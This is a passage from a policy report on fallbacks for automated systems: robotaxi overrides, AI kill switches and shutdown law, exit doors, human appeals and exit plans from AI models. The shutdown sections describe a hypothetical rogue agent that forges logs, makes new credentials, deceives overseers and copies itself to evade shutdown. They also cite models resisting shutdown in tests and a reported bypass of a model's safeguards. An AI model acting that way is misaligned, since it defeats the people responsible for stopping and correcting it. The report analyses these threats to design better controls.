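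The takeover experiments also support Tesla's case for leaving out the steering wheel. A passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, and would take many seconds to understand an emergency. A steering wheel would also let a passenger interfere with a car that was driving correctly. For sudden dangers, leaving it out may well be safer.

Tesla can also cite its safety record. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that, at the meeting on December 3, the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said he knew of "zero injuries". Ordinary traffic would produce about eight reported injuries over that distance, so a complete and comparable record with none would be good evidence that robotaxis cause fewer injuries per mile. But these are Tesla's own figures, and they include robotaxis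 that have steering wheels. They also cover far too few miles to show much about the rate of deaths.

A passenger could still help when a problem develops slowly. In September, somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as evidence and no crashes, and opens a review to decide whether to grant the petition. If the claim is true, the car has not detected its error, so nothing would prompt it to call for help. A passenger might notice the children and the sign but has no brake pedal.

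The Cybercab has a form of manual control. TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026) describes a video by a rider who found a virtual joystick on the car's touchscreen, suspected that passengers were not supposed to see it, and tried it. Tesla had not discussed the feature publicly. It may be intended only for moving the car around a depot or out of a tight space, which would not contradict Tesla's claim that the car needs no driver.

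The video suggests two weaknesses. The joystick was available to a passenger, who presumably had no training in using it. Some of the camera images on the screen also seemed to show where the car had been earlier, so anyone steering by them could have hit something they didn't show.

Austin's emergency crews trained with Tesla before the launch but still have concerns. Firefighters sometimes have to move a car that blocks a road or a hydrant. Matthew McElearney, a chief in the city's fire department, said that the Cybercab's touchscreen needs power, limits the car's speed and takes some finesse to use. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, adds that the touchscreen may not work for someone with gloves or sweaty hands, or if the car is damaged. McElearney wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel, and has similar concerns about Waymo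 and Zoox vehicles.

This objection is stronger than the complaint that passengers can't drive the car. A firefighter is awake, trained and standing next to the vehicle, and may have a minute to move it, which is a realistic amount of time. The control is the weak point because it depends on the car's electrical power. Tesla's other method, which Musk described at the shareholder meeting, is for staff to move stuck cars remotely, and that needs both power and a data connection. A crash that cut the power could disable both methods, and crews would have to drag the car away. A simple mechanical way to release the brakes and turn the wheels would avoid this shared dependence on power without giving passengers a steering wheel.

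Private ownership will make recovery harder. Musk said Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs in December, but that the software to let owners recover a stuck car was not finished. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, has said the car can have a steering wheel and pedals "if we have to".

### Zoox and the exemption process

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, also makes a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and it first tried the same approach as Tesla. According to Axios, Zoox certified its own vehicle in 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation, and a standoff of about two years followed before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption.

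In August 2025, the agency let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads without charging passengers. The letter from NHTSA (2025) sets 28 conditions, several of which describe an override:

- A trained remote assistant must be on duty, attentive at all times, and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over.
- Staff must be available to travel to any vehicle, take control of it and move it to a safe place.
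- Zoox must train these staff in emergency response and monitor their performance.
- Zoox must report every vehicle that stops in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and cannot continue without outside help.
- It must also report each time a vehicle loses its connection to the operations centre for more than 15 seconds.

These conditions cover much of what Koopman asks for. The assistant has authority to stop the vehicle without waiting for a request from it. The reports would show how often the override was unavailable. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed the letter allows, a vehicle covers about 300 metres in 15 seconds, and no assistant can stop it during that time.

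The public version of the letter, from which NHTSA removed some passages, sets no limit on the number of vehicles per assistant and no deadline for staff to reach a stranded vehicle. The experiments on complacency showed that ordering people to be attentive at all times doesn't make them attentive, so regulators could ask for measured response times instead.

In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight safety standards, including the one for brakes. The legal ground, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and the agency can adjust what it authorises as the technology develops.

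The cap explains much of Tesla's choice, because Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the million and an exemption would not allow that. But the cap would not have prevented a launch with 45 cars, or with the thousand or so that Tesla had built. WardsAuto reports that Tesla had not applied for an exemption, which would have required a detailed analysis showing that the car was at least as safe as one that met the standards.

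To get the exemption, Zoox had to make its safety argument before charging passengers, and the public could comment on the application. The regulator can also impose conditions on what happens when the vehicle fails. The exemption does not prove that Zoox's vehicle is safer than Tesla's. Tesla may have equally good remote staff and procedures, but outsiders have fewer ways to check.

### When an override only assigns blame

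A company can name a person as the override even if nobody could do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The person takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

The reviewer of the ten-command agent could easily end up in this position. After the accident, the company's documentation would correctly show that a qualified employee was on duty, received an alert and had a working stop button, even though the employee had no chance of saving the first 130 records. Laws that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, could produce the same result if companies satisfy them by appointing somebody without checking whether that person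 would have time to intervene.

A human override is a real fallback if ordinary staff on an ordinary shift can take the action needed to prevent the harm in time, using information and controls that still work after the main system has failed. The company should have measured this in unannounced drills. If reviewers stop the agent in time in only half of the drills, the override has a probability of failure on demand of about 50%. The company can still keep the override, but it should plan its backups and other fallbacks around that figure, and should not discipline a reviewer for being as slow as reviewers were in the drills.

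## Emergency shutdown

An override lets the person supervising an AI agent stop it. Emergency shutdown is for cases where that person has not noticed the problem, or where whoever runs the agent cannot or will not stop it. Someone else, such as a cloud company, an internet provider or a government official, may then have to stop it. They can do so only if they control something the agent needs, such as its computers, its network connection or its access to a model.

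### What can be stopped, and by whom

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare AI shutdown with the safety systems that halt a refinery when conditions become hazardous. A refinery is in one place, but an AI system depends on equipment and software that may belong to several companies. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore describe several levels at which someone could intervene. Each level has one or more owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may have had no part in building the model. The owner can usually act narrowly or broadly, as in these examples:

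| Level | Typical owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole building |
| Network | Internet providers | Block one computer's IP (internet) address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Model access | Developer or cloud provider | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
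| Agent software | Deployer | Revoke one agent's passwords | Stop every agent the company runs |

A broad action is more likely to stop the agent responsible, but it also disrupts more uninvolved people. Whoever chooses the action has to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who controls that action, and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that it worked. A deployer can settle much of this in advance by keeping a list of emergency contacts and testing it on a weekend.

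Stopping the model may not stop its effects. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, distinguishes between stopping a model from planning, stopping anyone from using it, and stopping the commands it has already sent. Suppose an agent schedules 300 payments for the next morning and the developer withdraws the model overnight. The bank will still make the payments unless somebody cancels them, so the company's shutdown procedure has to include the bank.

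Engineers could also build a shutdown into the chips. Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, as suggesting a "keep-alive signal", in which a chip would run only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. The chip would stop if the authorities stopped sending the message or if the connection broke. An agent that issued ten commands a second could still complete up to 600 after the last message. The design also creates a common-cause failure. If the system that sends the messages broke down, every chip that relied on it would stop within a minute, including those used by hospitals.

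Whatever the level, a shutdown must not depend on the model's cooperation, since models have sometimes interfered with attempts to stop them in tests, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*

### A misused commercial account

Suppose a criminal opens an account with an AI developer and uses an agent to break into small businesses' computer systems. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can suspend the account within seconds. If the criminal opens another, the developer can block the IP address or the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. These actions are narrow, and none requires a court order or another company's help.

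Shutdown works well here once the developer knows about the misuse, but detecting misuse can take much longer than stopping it. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". If the developer takes 60 days to notice a break-in and one minute to suspend the account, a one-second switch would prevent almost no additional harm, and better monitoring would help far more. Suspending the account also does not recover stolen data or remove a program that the agent has left on a victim's computer.

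The developer may not always be able to cut off only the criminal. If the criminal uses the model through another company's product, the developer may see only that company's account, and suspending it would cut off all of the company's customers. The developer then has to ask the company to find the user. If the criminal has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, only the owner of the computers or the network can intervene.

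### An agent outside the developer's control

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A medium-sized firm licenses a model for private use, adapts it for cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

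Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order, from detection to cutting off electricity, and explain why each might fail:

1. **Detection.** The firm relies on logs that the agent has falsified.
2. **Revoking the agent's passwords.** The agent has created new ones, and nobody has a complete list.
3. **Shutdown by the developer.** The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its computers.
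4. **Shutdown by the data centre operator.** The operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach. A court could order it to act, but this would take time.
5. **Forced disconnection from the network.** The authorities would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed connection could be enough for the agent to continue.
6. **Cutting the electricity.** Data centres have backup power. In two recent events, it kept them running after they lost their connection to the grid.

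In this case, the data centre operator is probably the best one to call. The operator can disconnect the computers that the firm rents without the agent's passwords or the developer's help, and can leave the other tenants running. Cutting power to the building would affect every tenant. Colgan and colleagues also regard the grid as a weak backstop because they conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly.

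Even disconnecting the agent quickly would come too late to prevent much of the harm, because the agent would already have spent weeks inside hospital and utility systems. Each victim would still have to find and remove any access the agent had created, since another attacker might use it.

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could itself cause several of these six responses to fail together, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Because the responses share this possible cause of failure, they give much less protection than six independent ones would.

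Disconnection also works only if the agent cannot move first. If investigators need two days to find the data centre and another to get it disconnected, an agent that could copy itself elsewhere in an hour would probably be gone. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply to agents that can re-establish themselves this quickly. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many places. However, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a worldwide cutoff almost impossible, told Hall that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

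### When stopping does harm

Robotaxis provide the best evidence that a shutdown can be dangerous, because a car that stops to avoid a crash can block emergency crews. According to Koopman and Widen, none of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department was definitively shown to have injured anyone, but each risked delaying help or distracted crews. Eleven happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country. The harm from stopping therefore depends on where a car stops, which its estimate of crash risk may not take into account.

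Many cars can also stop at once. Koopman and Widen describe a stranding that people blamed on a concert, which had overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert was on a different street from the stopped cars. They ask what would happen if an earthquake or another disaster cut off communications or traffic lights across a city.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that some waited in the road and added to the congestion. In spring 2026, a system failure stopped Baidu's robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, China, some with passengers inside.

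A stop rule that is sensible for one car can be dangerous for a fleet. Other drivers can go round one stopped car, but a hundred cars stopped at a hundred junctions can block every route a fire engine could take. The same would happen if a regulator responded to a fatal crash by ordering an operator to halt all its cars immediately. Unless the cars are an immediate danger, it would be safer to order the operator to accept no new passengers, let the cars finish their current trips and then park them. The operator should rehearse this procedure, including with the phone network switched off.

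### A safe stopped state for an embedded model

An AI model in a hospital, a bank or a power grid has no roadside to pull over to. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is really a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. To degrade safely, the deployer has to decide in advance what the system should do without the model. Here are three hypothetical examples:

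| Model's job | If the model simply stops | A safer stopped state |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | New patients wait in an unsorted queue | Nurses receive the latest list and sort new arrivals by hand |
| Decides which card payments may be fraudulent | Either every payment fails or every fraud succeeds | Fixed rules approve small payments on known cards and hold the rest |
| Sets the output of power stations | Output stays fixed while demand changes | Conventional controllers take over, with operators watching |

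In each case, something other than the model has to take over after a shutdown, and it has to be ready beforehand. Nurses who have not sorted patients by hand for two years will be slow at it. The payment rules must run on computers that the shutdown does not affect.

The safest state can also depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Holding all large card payments is an inconvenience for ten minutes but could ruin a business over two weeks. The deployer therefore needs one plan for the first few minutes and another for continuing to work without the model.

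A shutdown has already caused this kind of harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both worldwide. The think tank CEPA reported that the order was meant to stop attackers from using the models but "ended up hurting cyber defenders". People had been using the models to find and fix security weaknesses as well as to exploit them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), a limited set of vetted users regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, so any security team that relied on Fable 5 went without it for at least 18 days.

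### Shutdown bills and orders

No general law yet gives American officials the power to shut down a dangerous AI model, although state and federal politicians have proposed several.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, had a weaker shutdown provision, which an analysis for the California State Assembly described as "a disclosure requirement only". Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not have had to maintain that ability.

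Newsom returned to the subject in Executive Order N-9-26, which he signed on September 18, 2026. The order told a state agency to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch, verified by an independent organisation "on an ongoing basis", would be feasible and effective. It did not create a kill switch itself. Ongoing verification is important because a kill switch, like any other fallback, needs regular tests.

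Under the resulting recommendations, which the state published on November 18, developers would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its system. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut down large systems, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

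These are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A demonstration in which a developer switched off a model in one data centre would not show that it could do so everywhere, or that it could stop commands the model had already sent.

The verification also depends on auditors who are willing to report a failure. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would reduce this pressure.

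Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Huxiu, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend access to them and shut them down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other agencies, could order a company to use these controls. The triggers include at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic losses, and an AI system trying to evade its shutdown mechanism. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of millions of dollars a day.

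Huxiu objects that a shutdown after ten deaths limits a disaster but does not prevent one. But acting on the first sign of trouble could interrupt important services for no reason. The trigger that fires when a system evades shutdown partly answers this objection, since it does not require anyone to die first. It would not help with a system that makes dangerous mistakes but never resists being stopped, the kind of failure SOTIF addresses. For these failures, Huxiu prefers limits on individual actions, such as a maximum payment or a delay before an important operation. The override for the booking service works on the same principle, because it holds a risky action without anyone having to decide whether the agent is out of control.

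Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee. Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 as another proposal to require AI kill switches. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The remark in the title refers to systems "created in the US", and a British official cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. But Britain could require its hospitals and banks to be able to disconnect a foreign model. That would not stop the model elsewhere, but it could protect services that people in Britain depend on.

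Colgan and colleagues criticise current American proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. In their example, even an official with clear authority would achieve nothing by ordering the developer to stop an agent that ran on someone else's computers.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified "remain dangerously unclear". These questions are connected because who should decide depends on how much the shutdown would disrupt.

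The developer knows the system best and can usually act fastest, but it loses money and customers by shutting it down. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. A government does not lose sales, but Huxiu warns that officials could misuse the power for commercial competition, control of information or geopolitics. Another AI model could decide faster than either, but it might miss the same problems as the first model, as the studies of correlated errors suggest.

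The June order shows how difficult the government's position can be. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone, including users the order did not cover.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get round Fable 5's safeguards, making a cyber weapon operable. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a narrow way round the safeguards, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that the government already knew about these and that other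 public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The shutdown may have removed a serious danger if Sacks was right, but it removed very little if Anthropic was right that attackers could have used another model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, which is hard to explain if the capability itself was the danger, though those models may have had better safeguards. The later decision to lift the controls does not show who was right, because Anthropic had worked on the government's concerns in the meantime.

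The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the government could plausibly use export controls, but points out that they had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American computers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to some remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls unprecedented. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic cooperated instead of challenging the order in court, so it did not ask a judge to review the evidence or the government's legal powers.

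Europeans had particular reason to worry because an American official had cut off a service that their companies used. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the cutoff should not be seen as a deliberate kill switch against Europe, whether the security concern was legitimate or misguided. That may be true, but a European hospital that lost access to a model would face the same problem whatever the motive.

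Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the order followed no clear standard. He wants Congress to define one, along with a proper procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

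A reasonable standard would demand less evidence for a cheap shutdown than for an expensive one. Suppose a shutdown costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm H if it is. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real is greater than

C / H

Suspending one customer's account for an hour might cost $1,000 and prevent a $1 million theft, so a 0.1% chance of theft is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a popular model worldwide for a day might cost $500 million. To justify a withdrawal that would prevent $5 billion of damage, the official would need to think the damage was at least 10% likely. If the withdrawal would prevent only half the damage, because attackers could switch to another model, the threshold would double to 20%.

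Deployers and developers should be able to take narrow actions on slight suspicion without waiting for permission. A worldwide shutdown needs stronger evidence, preferably from an assessor who works for neither the company nor the government. Because a court may take too long, a law could let a named official order a shutdown for 48 hours. The shutdown would then end unless a judge had examined the evidence and extended it. This would limit how long an unjustified shutdown could last, though it would not prevent every one.

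Some critics oppose government kill switches. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a hypothetical AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control. A switch that relied on those passwords would not work. The title's claim is more extreme, but a central switch would certainly be dangerous if an attacker took control of it. If it could stop every model in the country's hospitals and power grids, the attacker could use it to cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

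Separate switches would reduce this danger. Each hospital or grid company could keep a local control that disconnects the model and starts the replacement, and an official could telephone them with the order to use it. This would be slower than a central switch, and some of them might not answer. But an attacker would have to break into each local control, and staff could refuse an order they could not verify.

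## Egress: ways out for people and organisations

An emergency shutdown requires someone with the authority and equipment to stop the system. The people affected by the system often have neither, so they need a way to leave that does not depend on it. Building codes have long dealt with the simplest case, getting out of a room.

### Exit doors

OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees in American workplaces be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times "without keys, tools, or special knowledge". The door may not have any device or alarm whose failure could block escape. In an official interpretation, OSHA (1973) allows a latch to have a knob or handle if the way to use it is "obvious even in darkness". Most workplaces need at least two exit routes, as far apart as practical, so that one fire does not block both.

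These requirements apply however unlikely a fire is, so an employer may not lock an exit on the grounds that the building has good sprinklers. The only exception is for mental, penal and correctional facilities, which may lock people in if supervisors are on duty continuously and the employer has a plan for getting everyone out. Supervisors must be there because people who are locked in need someone else's help to leave.

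NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) explains that a "fail safe" lock unlocks when it loses power, while a "fail secure" lock stays locked. These terms usually describe the outside of the door, according to iDigHardware (2022), a website about door hardware. On most doors the inside handle works mechanically with either kind of lock. An office can therefore use a fail secure lock to keep burglars out during a power cut without trapping its staff, although people often assume that every exit needs a fail safe one.

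Some locks do affect people trying to leave. An electromagnetic lock holds the door shut from both sides, so it has to release when the power fails. Stairwell doors also need to unlock when the power fails, because smoke can force people out of the stairs and back into the building. Since its 2024 edition, the International Building Code has required electrified locks on stairwell doors to unlock if they lose power, according to iDigHardware.

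Designers of AI systems can decide separately what an agent may do after a failure and how a customer can leave. If an agent's permission system breaks down, it should probably refuse new actions by the agent, as a fail-secure lock stays locked when the power fails. But the customer should still be able to download data, cancel payments and close the account.

### Car doors that need electricity

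In many electric cars, pressing a button signals a motor to release the door latch. If the car loses power, the button does nothing and people inside need a mechanical release.

In September 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into an estimated 174,290 Tesla Model Y cars from the 2021 model year. The agency had nine reports of outside door handles that stopped working when the car's low-voltage battery ran down. Most commonly, a parent got out and then could not reopen a door to reach a child in the back seat. Four owners broke a window. None reported seeing a low-battery warning, and nobody was injured.

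These cars have manual releases inside, but a small child may be unable to reach or use one. The doors have no mechanical release on the outside. An owner can restore power by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the exterior, but this takes special knowledge, which building codes forbid exits to require. By late October NHTSA had 16 reports, and it asked Tesla to describe its plan for removing trapped occupants when the power is low (NHTSA, 2025).

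A separate petition concerned the 2022 Model 3. Its front doors have an unlabelled mechanical lever near the window switches, and its back doors have no mechanical release. The petitioner's car lost power in a head-on collision and caught fire. He could not find the lever and escaped through a rear window, according to *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) refused to open a defect investigation. It had found only the petitioner's own complaint among about 179,000 cars, and no federal standard requires mechanical releases to be labelled or in a particular place. The existing standard is meant to keep doors closed in a crash so that people are not thrown out.

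The regulator's figure of one complaint in 179,000 cars is weak evidence of whether the release works as a fallback, because it combines the chance of needing the release with the chance of failing to find it. If 100 of those cars had lost power in a crash and one driver could not get out, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 1%. If only two had lost power, it would be 50%.

Other counts are higher because they cover more models and years. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Door Handle Failures* put the regulator's total at more than 140 complaints about doors on various Teslas. Fortune (2025) reported a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 15 deaths over ten years in a dozen crashes where a Tesla caught fire and occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. Some of these people might have died anyway. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Investigation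 Over Door Handles* (2025) points out that crash tests would not have revealed the problem, because they measure whether people survive the impact, not whether they can get out quickly afterwards.

Tesla had considered the loss of power. Fortune reports that staff raised concerns about electric handles with Elon Musk while developing the Model 3, and that he insisted on them, with manual releases as a backup. The front-door release is mechanical and independent of the battery, so it passes most of the tests for a good fallback, but it fails if a frightened passenger does not know it exists. Knowing about the release matters even more in the Cybercab, whose passengers have no other physical controls.

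China has gone furthest in regulating these doors. Its new standard requires every door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release both inside and outside. The inside release must be easy to see and have a permanent marking at least 10 by 7 millimetres. The outside handle must open the door without tools after testing. Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026) reports that the rules apply to new models from January 1, 2027, and from 2029 to models already approved. Potter's *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* reports that China's market regulator drafted further limits in October 2026 that could halt production of some designs.

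A fingernail-sized marking would be hard to read in a dark, smoke-filled car, so it matters a lot where the manufacturer puts the handle. The outside release is just as important. The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026) cites Chinese state media as reporting that a driver died in a burning Xiaomi car because passers-by could not open the doors.

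In August 2026, Tesla and eight other companies recalled 4.3 million cars in China, including 2.98 million Teslas. *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) explains that the mechanical door releases were too close in colour to the trim around them. Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision. The recall exists because the electrical system may fail in a collision. The label would still work without power, but the update helps only if the system survives long enough to lower the windows.

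The United States and the European Union are moving more slowly. NHTSA has begun work on a possible rule requiring a "robust and obvious" way out of every car, but Kovac reports that other safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A bill that would force the regulator to act has passed only a House committee. Three European Parliament committees voted in November for doors that people can open mechanically from inside and outside, and the full parliament should vote in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

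### A person who can decide again

When software refuses someone a loan or a benefit, that person needs a way out of the decision. In practice, this means reaching a human with the authority to consider the case afresh.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 allows more automated decisions but keeps these safeguards. California regulations that apply from January 2027 generally let people opt out of automated processing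 for important decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because a company could avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Courts have begun to close this gap. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that humans had little more than a symbolic role in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

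Few organisations publish how many people ask for a human review under Article 22. American health insurance has better figures, although people as well as software make the original decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers running private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

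Appeals therefore changed the outcome for about one refusal in ten. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably right more often. But if they were wrong even half as often as the appealed ones, appeals missed nearly four-fifths of all wrong refusals. Another KFF analysis, of plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed. When a company cites its low number of appeals as evidence of accuracy, that number may only reflect an appeals process that is hard to use.

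From 2013 to 2015, a Michigan state computer system accused people of unemployment fraud, often without any employee checking. Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which the system often sent to online accounts they no longer used. When the state later reviewed 22,427 decisions that the computer had made alone, it found no fraud in 93% of them. Human review could change the result, but for most of these people it came only after the state had demanded money from them.

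A reviewer also has to decide the case afresh. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. One reason is that reviewers tend to defer to the software, as the radiologists did when the suggested classification was wrong. An organisation can reduce this deference by having the reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing the software's answer, though this takes longer than checking a score.

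Delay can also make the right useless. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, and two more if the case is complex. That may be soon enough for someone refused a credit card, but a family turned down for a flat will lose it to someone else. For urgent decisions, the organisation could hold the flat or keep paying a benefit until a person has looked at the case.

The exit-door rule suggests that the refusal should include a phone number or a button that reaches a reviewer, so that people don't have to look up legal terms. The organisation should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody has contested. If reviewers reverse 20 out of 500, about 4% of uncontested decisions are probably wrong, however few people complain.

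### A working exit from a frontier model

An organisation that depends on an AI model also needs a way to stop using it. The developer might withdraw the model, raise the price or go bankrupt, or the organisation might find that the model is less safe than the developer claimed.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, requires them to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must let the company stop using the service without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The company must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier continues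 the service.

These duties apply whatever the supplier says about its reliability, but they don't define "sufficiently tested", so a company might comply with only a discussion around a table. The transition period also helps only if the supplier can keep providing the service. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, a contract promising six more months of service would not have helped a bank in Frankfurt.

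Consider a hospital that uses a frontier model to draft 400 discharge letters a day. It needs four things to be able to leave.

The hospital chooses a substitute model from another company, because the June order removed both of Anthropic's newest models at once. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so every three months the hospital runs 300 old cases through the substitute and has doctors check the letters. If they find no serious errors, the rate of serious errors is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The hospital should also check that it reaches the two models through separate cloud accounts.

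The second requirement is **retained manual skill**. Staff must be able to write letters without any model for at least a few days, and they may lose this ability sooner than expected. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. Still, the hospital could reasonably ask each doctor to write a few letters a week unaided.

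The hospital keeps its own copies of its instructions, test cases and past letters. If it has trained a customised version of the developer's model, it usually cannot take that version away, so it has to keep the training examples and repeat the training on another model. It may also have to rebuild its search index, because one model cannot use the numerical codes that another produced to represent documents. Indexing 10 million pages at 100 pages a second would take about 28 hours.

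Finally, the hospital needs **a deadline** for bringing the substitute into use. If staff can write 250 letters a day by hand, the backlog grows by 150 a day. If the hospital will accept at most 1,500 late letters, it has ten days. A substitute that needs three weeks of security approval would miss the deadline, so the hospital should get the approval now.

### What hospitals have learned from downtime

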